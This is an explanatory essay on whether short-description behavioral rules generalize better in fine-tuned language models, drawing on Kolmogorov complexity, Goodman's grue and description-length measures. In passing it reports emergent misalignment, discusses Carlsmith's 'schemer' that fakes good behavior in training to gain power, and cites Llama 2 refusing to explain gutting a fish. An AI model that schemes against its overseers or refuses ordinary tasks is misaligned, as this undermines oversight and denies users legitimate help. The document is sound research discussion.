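# Description length of a behavioral constraint as a predictor of how it generalizes

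## The hypothesis and what makes a rule short or long

Developers first train a large language model to predict enormous amounts of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples that show the conduct they want, such as honest answers or refusals of dangerous requests. One purpose of fine-tuning is to give the model behavioral constraints, which are rules or values that should govern what it does, for example "Do not deceive the user."

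Many rules fit any given set of examples, and what the model does in a new situation depends on which one it learned. One hypothesis is that a constraint people can state briefly, in concepts the model already has, generalizes more reliably than one patched together from arbitrary conditions. Brief here means short in description length, the number of bits it takes to state something in a given code. No experiment appears to have tested the whole hypothesis directly. The evidence comes from information theory, philosophy and machine learning, and each piece bears on a different part of the argument.

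### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on ten thousand conversations. In every one, the assistant tells the truth, even where a lie would have pleased the user or closed a sale. The developers' intended rule is "do not deceive the user". But the conversations also fit the rule "do not deceive the user, except about insurance sold in three named towns", because none of them mentions insurance in those towns.

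Hardly anyone would expect a model to learn such a silly exception, but this is harder to explain than it seems, because the data do not rule it out. The developers could exclude it by adding some honest conversations about insurance in the three towns, but rules with other exceptions, such as for boat hire or stamp auctions, would still fit. If twenty topics never come up in training, and a rule may either forbid or permit deception on each of them, then 2^20 rules (just over a million) fit the examples perfectly. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, makes the same point about science in general, where infinitely many models fit the data however much people collect. In the textbook example of fitting a curve to points on a graph, some polynomial of degree n−1 passes exactly through any n points, but it typically does very badly on fresh points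 from the same source (Grünwald, *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*).

The insurance exception is harder to detect than the wiggly curve, which new data points would expose. New conversations of the same kind as the training examples wouldn't reveal the exception, because they too would include none about insurance from the three towns. The two rules produce different behavior only out of distribution, in situations unlike the examples used in training. It would matter a good deal which rule the model learned if, for example, an insurance broker in one of the towns licensed the assistant.

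A rule like the one with the exception is a gerrymandered constraint, named after the practice of drawing electoral districts with contorted borders. Its boundary doesn't match any concept the model has, so anyone stating the rule must spell out its arbitrary conditions.

### Three claims inside the hypothesis

"Generalizes more reliably" covers at least three claims, and one could be true while the others are false.

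The selection claim is that when several rules fit the training examples, the model tends to learn the shortest one. In the insurance case, the company can check this by asking the trained assistant about insurance in the three towns.

The reach claim is that, once a model has learned a rule, a compact rule governs its behavior consistently further from the training examples than a longer one would. For example, an assistant that learned honesty from customer-service chats may or may not stay honest when it writes a report for another program, negotiates with a supplier, or answers in Welsh. The claim is that it is more likely to do so if the rule it learned is compact.

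The persistence claim is that a compact rule survives further training better than a longer one. For example, if the company fine-tunes the assistant again six months later, this time on advertising copy, the assistant should be more likely to stay honest if it learned honesty as a compact rule.

Evidence for one of these is only weak evidence for the others. Training might favor short rules because of how it searches for good parameters, yet the resulting model might still follow them inconsistently in unfamiliar settings. A rule could also generalize widely and then disappear after a little more fine-tuning.

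The word "reliably" is also ambiguous. Behavior can generalize widely, appearing in many situations unlike the training examples. It can generalize predictably, so that people who know the training data could say beforehand what would happen. It can also generalize as intended. In practice, behavior can have one of these properties without the others. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* examines emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general. This generalization is wide, but experts failed to predict it in a pre-registered survey. The paper also reports that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. If "be bad" is a shorter rule than "be bad in this one respect", that result supports the hypothesis, even though the behavior that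 generalizes is not what developers want.

Training an assistant to be honest raises a milder form of the same problem. The rule "say what most people would accept as true" fits every training conversation in which most people are right, and it is about as short as the intended rule. Machine-learning researchers use the term "shortcut" for a simple rule that fits the training examples but is not what the developers meant. Preferring short rules gets rid of the insurance exception but does not, by itself, prevent shortcuts.

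### Description length and the choice of language

Comparing rules by length requires an agreed way of writing them down. The standard starting point is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Grünwald leads up to it with strings of 10,000 bits, which show that regularity makes a short description possible. One string is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line program prints it. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability the shortest program that prints it is roughly as long as the string, because the program has to contain the string in full. A third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and the length of its shortest program falls in between.

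The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to functions, so K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the function f. A behavioral constraint is a function that takes a situation and a proposed reply and returns "allowed" or "forbidden", so K(rule) is the length of the shortest program that gives the right verdict every time. The conditional version, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input, without counting the length of y. For example, a French translation of a novel is a long string, but producing it takes much less additional information given the English original and a good dictionary.

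No program can compute K(x) for every x, so in practice people use approximations. K(x) also depends on the programming language, since a string that has a short program in one language may need a long one in another.

The invariance theorem limits the damage. Take two general-purpose languages, A and B. Then there is a constant c such that, for every x,

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c.$$

To run a Python program on a machine that accepts only LISP, one puts a Python interpreter, written in LISP, in front of the program. The interpreter's length is the same constant for every program, so the shortest LISP description of x can exceed the shortest Python description by at most that constant. The same argument works in the other direction. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) use this pair of languages and add that the constant may be large but stops mattering once the strings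 are long enough.

Behavioral rules are too short for the theorem's constant to be negligible. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reproduces a remark in which Kolmogorov supposed that reasonable languages would agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". A difference of hundreds of bits is small for a genome, but it can exceed the difference in length between two behavioral rules. For example, if the plain honesty rule takes 48 bits in some language and the rule with the insurance exception takes 112 (a way of arriving at such figures comes later), they differ by 64 bits. With a constant of 300 bits, the theorem allows a second language in which the rule with the exception is the shorter one.

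For short sequences, according to *LT^2C^2* (2013), the dependence of complexity on the choice of machine becomes a fundamental problem, since any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. Shaw and colleagues face the same problem with neural networks, because their guarantees hold up to a constant that becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex. Scorzato gives the most extreme version, in which any theory, however complicated, can be written as "Ξ = 0" by introducing a new symbol Ξ that stands for all of its assumptions at once.

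The constant also matters in arguments about AI. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith asks whether training that prefers simple goals would favor a "schemer", a model that fakes good behavior during training in order to get power later. He suspects that people who dismiss the constant are assuming "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is an objective matter which all the different measures track. He doesn't assume this view. Leaving it out seems the right default for the insurance example too, because the result there depends on a few dozen bits.

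### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had found the same difficulty in ordinary reasoning from experience. His "new riddle of induction" uses an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, say January 1, 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. "Bleen" is defined the same way with the colors swapped. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the evidence for "all emeralds are green" is equally evidence for "all emeralds are grue", but the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined in 2030 will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

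Goodman argued that whether grue is complicated depends on which words one starts with. It seems complicated if one starts with ordinary color words, because defining it then also requires a date.

| Hypothesis | Basic words "green" and "blue" | Basic words "grue" and "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| Emeralds are green | All emeralds are green | All emeralds are grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen |
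| Emeralds are grue | All emeralds are green if examined before 2030, and otherwise blue | All emeralds are grue |

In either language, the hypothesis stated with that language's own color word is short, and the other hypothesis has to mention the date. Banning predicates whose definitions mention a time does not help, because for a native speaker of the grue language, the definition of "green" mentions one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman*, the two languages are symmetrical in all their semantic and syntactic properties, so neither grammar nor logic can separate the good predicates from the bad.

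The insurance rule works the same way. Let "blunk" mean to deceive someone about anything other than insurance in the three towns, and "blonk" mean to deceive someone about insurance in the three towns. In a language with these two verbs and no word for deceiving, the rule with the exception is "do not blunk the user", while the rule requiring plain honesty is longer, "do not blunk or blonk the user".

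Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in a great many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, and when two hypotheses have the same record, the one with the better-entrenched predicate overrides the other. This describes what people do fairly well, but it may not justify their doing it. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that it fails as a solution, and Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, observes that the entrenched vocabulary may reflect an accident of history.

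Other philosophers appeal to nature. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution shaped human senses to pick up properties worth tracking, so green things look alike to people because noticing them helped their ancestors survive. Hilary Putnam, Ruth Millikan and Richard Boyd also gave natural properties a central place. Aaronson (2011) is sympathetic to this view in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, arguing that grue goes "against the grain of the world" and that why it does so is a question about the world that analyzing language can't settle.

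If concepts reflect real regularities in the world, then a language model and its developers might end up with much the same ones. Whether human values are among such concepts is a harder question than whether green is. Buckner finds a reason for caution in adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make an image classifier mislabel them. In one case, a network labeled a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the networks were responding to features that predict the labels but that people cannot see, rather than to noise. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary new images well, and removing these features from the training images made networks harder to fool but less accurate. So a network can have useful concepts that are foreign to people, and a rule that is short in those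 concepts could look arbitrary to a person.

Computational learning theory offers a third reply, and it is the one with mathematics behind it. Suppose a learner considers a finite class H of hypotheses, one of which is true, and finds one that fits m randomly drawn examples. With probability at least 1−δ, that hypothesis will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples, provided that

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}.$$

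In the proof, a bad hypothesis is one that errs more often than ε. It fits m independent examples with probability below (1−ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below |H|(1−ε)^m. Setting this bound to δ and solving for m gives the number of examples needed. If every hypothesis in the class has a description of b bits, the class contains at most 2^b hypotheses, so the number of examples grows linearly with b. With ε and δ both at 1%, 48-bit rules require about 3,800 examples and 112-bit rules about 8,200. Aaronson regards this as close to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor.

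He then applies it to grue. Switching the basic vocabulary from green to grue lengthens descriptions by a constant, or at worst by a modest factor, because a grue speaker can define "green" once and reuse the definition. This overhead matters less as learning problems grow, so he calls grue a "small-n effect".

This helps little with behavioral constraints, because a single rule with a single exception is about as small as n gets. *Law without law* (2017), which uses Kolmogorov complexity, has the same limitation. It restates grue as a yes-or-no test whose answer flips after N observations, where N takes many bits to write down. Its theorem favors the pattern that has held so far, but only asymptotically, and an observer who has not yet reached N cannot use it to choose between the test that flips and the test that does not.

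The learning-theory guarantee also requires new examples to come from the same distribution as the old ones, which Aaronson considers its most serious drawback. If one conversation in a million concerns insurance in the three towns, the honest rule and the rule with the exception give different verdicts in at most one conversation in a million, so both fall well within a 1% error bound. Once the broker deploys the assistant, the distribution has changed and the bound no longer applies. Learning theory therefore supports preferring short rules only where the choice between these two rules makes no practical difference.

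Scorzato thinks the riddle has a solution based on measurement. A theory written as "Ξ = 0" looks simple, but nobody can measure Ξ directly and report a value with an ordinary error bar, so this version is not truly equivalent to the original theory. He also concedes that no solution has gained wide acceptance after seventy years.

### Letting the model fix the language

The hypothesis concerns what a particular trained model will do, and that model already has a stock of concepts, so the hypothesis does not need a general solution to Goodman's riddle. The relevant length is the rule's relative description length, K(rule | model), which is the number of additional bits needed to specify the rule to something that already has the model's knowledge. Which predicates are basic is then an empirical question about the model.

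Conditioning on the model removes the arbitrary constant only if the model replaces the machine that runs the program. If the model's parameters are just extra data that the program can read, the program must still be written in some language, such as LISP or Python, and the constant remains. Pass (2026) makes the model the machine in *The Value of a Prompt*. His "program" specifies the random choices that a fixed language model makes as it generates text, and the shortest program that forces a given output has a length within two bits of the negative base-two logarithm of the output's probability. Pass contrasts this with Adrian Cosma's "prompting complexity", which treats the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text as the program. So even after choosing a model, one must still choose what counts as a program, and practical measures of a rule's length differ in that choice.

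Length then depends on the model as well as the rule, so a rule can be short for one model and long for another, such as a smaller predecessor. The hypothesis can also become circular. Carlsmith warns against "trivial simplicity", in which "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand". In a town of a thousand equally likely suspects, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" because it covers more people. If researchers measured a rule's length by how readily the model follows it after fine-tuning, the selection claim would be true by definition. Testing the claim requires a measure of length that they can apply before fine-tuning starts.

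### Pointing to a concept and defining it

Suppose a model already knows what deception is and has 65,536 concepts, all equally likely to appear in a rule. Since 65,536 is 2^16, a 16-bit label can pick out any one of them. The honesty rule, "do not deceive the user", needs labels for "not", "deceive" and "user", which take 48 bits if we ignore grammar. The exception needs labels for at least "insurance" and each town, which add 64 bits and bring the longer rule to 112.

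The 16 bits needed to point to a concept do not depend on how much the concept contains. A full definition of deception could be very long, because it would have to cover half-truths, misleading silence, bluffing at poker, surprise parties and much else. The model already learned all that, or some approximation of it, from its training text, so a rule that uses the concept does not have to include the definition.

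Carlsmith roughly estimates how much information it takes to define a concept and how much it takes to point to one the model already has. If a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes up at most about a million parameters. He considers this a conservative upper bound on the size of a definition. Pointing to one concept in a model with 2^50 of them, about a thousand trillion, would take no more than 50 bits on average. He also asks why pointing to a complicated concept should take more bits than pointing to a simple one. If a model already has both "pleasure" and "wabi-sabi" (the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty), "go for that" seems equally long for either. Perhaps the model stores concepts in something like a numbered list, with the simple ones first. Position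 15 would then take 4 bits and position 125,355 would take 17, but that difference is tiny compared with the difference in what the two concepts contain. Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely heavily on this picture of pointers and lists, and there is no strong reason to think that real networks keep such a list.

The assumption that all concepts are equally likely is also doubtful. Current language models are trained on plenty of philosophy, so they have the concept "grue", and on a flat list of concepts it takes the same 16 bits as "green". An efficient code would give more common concepts shorter labels, with about 10 bits for a concept that appears in one rule out of a thousand and about 30 for one that appears in one out of a billion. "Green" would then have a shorter label than "grue" because people use it far more often, which is Goodman's entrenchment again, expressed as a code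 length.

Distinguishing the two description lengths also clears up a dispute about emergent misalignment. Researchers have found that one direction in a model's internal activations, or a small number of them, controls much of the effect. Activations are long lists of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern in those numbers that can be strong or weak. Shifting the activations one way along this direction produces bad behavior in many different contexts. Some people have concluded that if one dimension is enough to capture goodness, then goodness must be simple, at least for a language model.

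A single direction for goodness is evidence that pointing to the concept takes few bits, but it doesn't show how much the concept contains. Models probably have only one or a few directions for "giraffe" too, and nobody could explain giraffes to an alien by sending those numbers, because they mean something only in combination with the rest of the network. Defenders of simplicity can fairly reply that the content is still bounded. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits into 8 gigabytes, and whatever notion of goodness it has must share that space with everything else the model has learned. However, that bound is 64 billion bits, far more than the 16 bits in the pointer.

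The amount of data needed to learn about goodness from nothing depends on the length of a full definition. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already read most of what people have written on the subject, so the relevant length is that of a description that picks out the model's existing concept, provided that concept is the one the developers have in mind.

The strongest doubts concern that proviso. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, accepts the emergent-misalignment result as a minor piece of good news. One of its two objections is that having a concept of goodness is different from being driven by it, and nobody knows how to make a model robustly pursue one chosen concept out of the many it has. This objection applies to the claims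 about reach and persistence, since a short pointer to a concept is of little use if the model follows it in some contexts and drops it in others.

The other objection is that the model's concept is probably slightly wrong. It might give too much weight to social consensus, for example. The page cites an exchange in which the language model Llama 2 refused to tell a user how to gut a fish, on the ground that this was not an appropriate or ethical activity. If the model's concept of deception had an error of that kind, developers could either point to the concept in 16 bits and accept the error, or add corrections. Corrections make the rule longer, so if the hypothesis is right, the corrected rule should generalize less reliably than the slightly wrong one.

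## Measuring a rule's length relative to a trained model

The figures of 48 and 112 bits come from an imaginary model with 65,536 equally likely concepts. Nobody has such a list for a real model, and no program can compute K(rule | model), so researchers use measurable substitutes. Some count the bits needed to write down a rule together with its errors. Others count the bits a model needs while it learns the rule from examples, and others look for the smallest program or prompt that makes the model follow the rule. These methods can give different answers about which of two rules is shorter.

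### A rule plus its errors

Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978. Under this principle, the best model M of some data D is the one with the smallest total

$$L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

In a two-part code, L(M) is the number of bits it takes to state the model, and L(D | M) is the number it takes to state the data to someone who already has the model.

In the insurance example, the data are the correct verdicts on ten thousand conversations. Both honesty rules predict every verdict, so L(D | M) is zero for both, and the totals are 48 bits for the plain rule and 112 for the rule with the exception. Suppose instead that a few of the conversations concern insurance in the three towns, and that the assistant deceives the customer in each. The plain rule gets these wrong, so its description must include a list of errors. Identifying one conversation among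 ten thousand takes about 13.3 bits. With four errors, the plain rule and its list take about 101 bits, still less than 112. With five, they take about 114, and the rule with the exception becomes the better description.

This works well for written rules, but a neural network contains no written rule to measure. Storing a model with 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 48 billion bits, whether it has learned plain honesty or honesty with an exception. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the size of the stored weights can greatly overestimate the information in them, particularly when a large model has trained on relatively little data. Fine-tuning usually meets these conditions.

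The variational code gives shorter descriptions because it stores each weight only as precisely as the predictions require. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) found that networks did compress their data with this code, but only with worse predictions. They used a different code to show that the networks with the best predictions can also compress data, which someone relying on the variational code could have wrongly ruled out.

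### Encoding labels while learning them

That code is the prequential code, short for "predictive sequential". Imagine that Alice has a list of conversations and the correct verdict on each, while Bob has only the conversations. They hold identical copies of a model and have agreed on how to train it. Alice sends the first verdict in a code based on the model's predictions, and both of them train their copies on it. She then sends the second verdict using the updated predictions, and so on to the end of the list. A verdict to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an expected verdict takes almost none and a surprising one takes many. The prequential code length is the total:

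$$L_{\text{preq}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where p with the subscript i−1 is the model's prediction after training on the first i−1 examples.

In the following invented example, a learner meets six verdicts under a natural rule and six under a gerrymandered one.

| Verdict | Probability, natural rule | Bits | Probability, gerrymandered rule | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
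| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Total, before rounding | | 1.45 | | 4.44 |

A learner that guessed throughout would need 6 bits. This one learns the natural rule after one or two examples, but its predictions under the gerrymandered rule are still uncertain at the end.

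Alice never has to describe the trained weights, because Bob gets the same ones by repeating the training. The prequential code therefore does much better with large networks. Using it, Blier and Ollivier found that deep learning models compress data well even when they have many parameters.

However, prequential length cannot distinguish the two honesty rules on the original ten thousand conversations. The rules agree on every conversation, so Alice sends the same message either way. To measure a difference, researchers have to add conversations on which the rules disagree, and the measured difference depends on how many they add.

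### Reading a concept out of a model

Researchers also use these codes to measure how easily a concept can be found inside a model. They leave the model unchanged and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property (such as whether a word is a noun) from the model's activations. They usually report the probe's accuracy, but a probe can be accurate because it has memorized the answers.

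In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured the code length of the labels instead. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the parts of speech of about 950,000 words. They compared this with a control task from John Hewitt and Percy Liang that assigns each distinct word a random part of speech, so "bank" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appears. The random tags are an extreme case of a gerrymandered rule, with a separate arbitrary condition for every word.

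On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the prequential code took 302,000 bits for the random tags and only 173,000 for the real ones. One layer up, the random tags took 515,000 bits and the real ones 96,000, or roughly 0.54 and 0.10 bits per word. Voita and Titov repeated the lowest-layer comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code for the random tags was never shorter. The variational code gave similar results to the prequential one here, and Voita and Titov speculate that it did poorly in Blier and Ollivier's image experiments because of the particular version used there.

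Researchers could apply the same method to honesty by labeling recorded conversations as deceptive or not, encoding those labels given the model's activations, and then doing the same with the labels that the insurance exception implies. This would measure extractability, which later experiments relate to the rules that models learn. A short code would mean that the information is easy to read from the activations, though the model's behavior might not depend on it.

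Splitting the code into parts can be misleading. To estimate the length of the probe alone, researchers subtract from the total code length the bits the labels would need under the fully trained probe. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues did this in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) for RoBERTa language models trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words, and for untrained copies with random weights. The probe's part was generally shortest for the untrained copies, because a probe can extract hardly anything from random activations and so learns almost nothing that needs describing. Judged by that part alone, the untrained networks would seem to encode grammar most simply.

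### Surplus and excess description length

Prequential length also grows with the size of the dataset. If the labels are partly unpredictable, each new one adds bits even after the model has learned everything it can. The result of comparing two code lengths can also depend on the dataset's size. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, encoded the labels of handwritten digits using several representations of the images. With 60 examples, features from a network trained on the digit images gave the shortest code. With 31,936 examples, those same features gave a code more than twice as long as features from a network trained on small photographs did.

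They propose surplus description length, which counts only the loss above a tolerance ε that the researcher chooses:

$$\text{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max(0,\; L_i - \varepsilon).$$

Here L_i is the expected loss on new examples after training on i examples. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the surplus in the invented example is 1.12 bits for the natural rule and at least 3.84 for the gerrymandered one. The second figure is a lower bound because the sixth verdict still took 0.32 bits, so the learner has not yet reached the tolerance. Reporting only a bound in such cases is an advantage over plain prequential length, which ranks representations even when none has solved the task. When Whitney and colleagues tested three layers of ELMo with only 461 examples, prequential length favored the lowest layer, which was the worst of the three with the full dataset, while the surplus measure gave only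 lower bounds for all three. The drawback of the surplus measure is that it requires choosing a tolerance and having enough data to reach it. Setting the tolerance at the best achievable loss is often impossible because nobody knows what that loss is.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace the tolerance with the loss that the trained model actually achieves on test examples from the same distribution:

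$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}.$$

The first term is the number of bits Alice sent, and the second is the number needed to encode n new labels with the final model. The difference estimates how much information the model absorbed from the training labels that helps it predict new ones. Researchers can compute it from ordinary training records and a test set. If the last probability in each column of the table is taken as final test performance, the excess is 1.45 − 6 × 0.0145, or about 1.37 bits, for the natural rule, and 4.44 − 6 × 0.322, or about 2.50 bits, for the gerrymandered one.

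The gap between the rules has shrunk from about 3 bits to about 1.1 because the learner has not fully learned the gerrymandered rule, and excess measures only what it has learned. If training had stopped after three verdicts, the excess would have been 1.17 bits for the natural rule and 0.28 for the gerrymandered one, reversing the order. So a small excess can mean either that a rule is short or that the model failed to learn it.

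Random labels show the problem most clearly. Suppose 1,000 verdicts come from coin flips. The model can't predict any of them, so the prequential length is about 1,000 bits. After training, it still can't predict new coin flips, so its test loss is about 1 bit per verdict and the excess is about 1,000 − 1,000 × 1 = 0 bits. Memorizing the training labels makes no difference, because they carry no information about the test labels. If training goes on so long that the model gets worse on new examples, the excess can turn negative. Yet a full description of the 1,000 verdicts would take about 1,000 bits. The excess is therefore about the same for "always allow" as for a rule with a separate arbitrary verdict for every case, which is about as gerrymandered as a rule can be.

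Finzi and colleagues found the same pattern with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, and estimated how much structure each model had learned, essentially as the area under the loss curve above the final loss. The estimate was low for an automaton so regular that the model learned it quickly, and for one so chaotic that the model made no progress. It was high only for an automaton with complicated but partly predictable behavior.

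Rare exceptions also add almost nothing to excess. Donoway and colleagues show that learning a rule that saves Δ bits per example on a fraction π of the inputs improves the expected test loss by only about πΔ bits per example. If one conversation in a million concerns insurance in the three towns, and learning the exception saves 1 bit on each of those, the exception contributes about 0.01 bits over ten thousand representative conversations, even though it took 64 bits to state.

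For some time it was unclear whether the difference between two code lengths is itself a code length. Finzi and colleagues point out that researchers can only put upper bounds on the two quantities, and subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give an upper bound on the difference. For a more rigorous estimate, they use a slower method that yields an explicit code for the trained model. The prequential estimate is typically several times larger, although the two estimates mostly rank datasets similarly. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a closely related difference is an upper bound on a description length of the trained parameters, relative to the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce. This difference subtracts the final model's loss on the training labels rather than its test loss.

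Excess depends on the training algorithm as well as on the rule and the model. A higher learning rate may lower the final test loss but make the early predictions worse, which lengthens the prequential code, and a lower rate may do the opposite. Donoway and colleagues see this dependence as useful because training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information. Anyone comparing two rules therefore has to keep the optimizer, the learning rate and the stopping point the same, and average over several orderings of the examples.

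Despite these problems, excess description length seems to depend on what a model already knows. In experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarize, teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand reduced the information it needed for a later task by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that a few bits in a single example can often bring out much of a model's maximum performance if the model already had the ability but wasn't showing it. We would expect this if the example only had to point to that ability.

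### The shortest program that reaches a target score

Researchers can also ask how large a program has to be to make a given model do a task well enough. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

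The program P can use the model, but the model's weights don't count toward P's length. This is close to K(rule | model), except that P may make some mistakes. The hypothesis in the title is that models gain almost all their knowledge in pre-training, and that later training mainly brings it to the surface. In terms of task complexity, this means that many hard tasks should have short programs once a pre-trained model is available.

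Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short Python programs and treated their lengths, not counting Python's libraries, as upper bounds on this minimum. Some programs contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, some contained a small set of extra weights, and some contained a compressed prompt. The models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, and the tasks were grade-school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and following instructions such as "use only lowercase".

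The programs were small. Before adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard score for overlap with reference translations. Instruction following needed longer programs, with the best scores requiring a little over a megabyte. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits, which gives another upper bound of this sort.

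Pre-training made good performance possible, but reaching the best scores could still take a long program. The mathematics score leveled off only at a program length of about 6.2 gigabytes for the pre-trained SmolLM3 and about 0.6 megabytes for the pre-trained Olmo3 7B. With the post-trained versions of both models, scores improved little beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes). This may be partly because post-training included training data for both the mathematics and the instruction tasks. Even so, relative description length changed greatly between two versions of the same model, so measurements on one version may not carry over to the next.

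These are upper bounds, and they can be very loose. Earlier researchers found that training only a model's output layer wasn't enough for mathematical reasoning, and concluded that such tasks need more than superficial adaptation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues then found other programs that were both shorter and more accurate. Storing the changes that fine-tuning makes to SmolLM3 takes about 3 billion bits at one bit per parameter, but the entire mathematics dataset, which can be used to repeat the training, fits into about 30 million.

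The evidence for behavioral constraints is indirect, because the three tasks test skills and nobody in this study measured the length of a rule like "do not deceive the user". The insurance exception adds 64 bits in the imaginary model, whereas the Python script that loads and applies a prompt takes 3,704 bits. The script would be the same for both honesty rules, so its length would cancel out in a comparison, but the unknown slack in each upper bound would remain and could easily exceed 64 bits.

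### Prompts as a code

For a behavioral constraint, the obvious candidate for a short program is usually a sentence telling the model to follow it. Researchers could search for the shortest prompt that makes a model behave honestly in, say, 99% of test conversations, and compare its length with that of the shortest prompt that produces honesty with the insurance exception. This is close to the usual form of the hypothesis, which is about constraints that people can state briefly.

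The number of bits needed to specify such a prompt to a particular model is a better measure of its length than the number of words. "Do not deceive the user" has five words and its Finnish translation, "Älä petä käyttäjää", has three, but the rule is equally complex in both languages. "Do not blunk the user" also has five words, but it is useless to a model that has never seen the invented verb "blunk" unless the prompt first defines it. Ten common words that the model predicts with an average of 2 bits each take 20 bits, while four unexpected ones at 16 bits each take 64, so the longer sentence has the shorter code. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure prompts this way, by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text. Pass's result, that the shortest program forcing a text has nearly this length, supports the choice.

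Prompt length has weaknesses of its own. The shortest prompt found may not be the shortest possible. Post-training teaches models to obey instructions, so prompts may work well on a chat model and badly on the pre-trained model it came from, even if both have the same concept of deception. A model might also follow a rule stated in a prompt but learn a different rule from examples.

### When the measure contains the result

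Prompts do have one important advantage, which is that nobody needs to train the model on the rule in order to measure them. Measures based on learning speed partly contain the outcome that the hypothesis is supposed to predict. In the prequential code, each label is new to the model when Alice sends it. Its expected length is therefore the model's expected loss on a fresh example at that stage of training. Writing L(θ) for that loss, the expected total is

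$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{preq}}] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_{i-1})].$$

A rule has a short prequential code if the model predicts new cases well after seeing few examples. Blier and Ollivier similarly note that a model which generalizes well at every dataset size will compress well. Researchers would therefore learn very little from finding that rules with short prequential codes generalize better to similar new examples. In the invented example, the final probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80 help determine the code lengths and are also the evidence that the learner generalizes the natural rule better. Excess description length has the same problem because its definition includes test loss.

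The overlap is smaller for the claims about reach and persistence. The sum includes no losses on conversations unlike those in the dataset, or losses measured after later fine-tuning on advertising copy. It would therefore be a real finding if rules with short codes also governed behavior in those conditions. Finzi and colleagues caution that their own measure of absorbed structure does not guarantee generalization to any particular out-of-distribution task.

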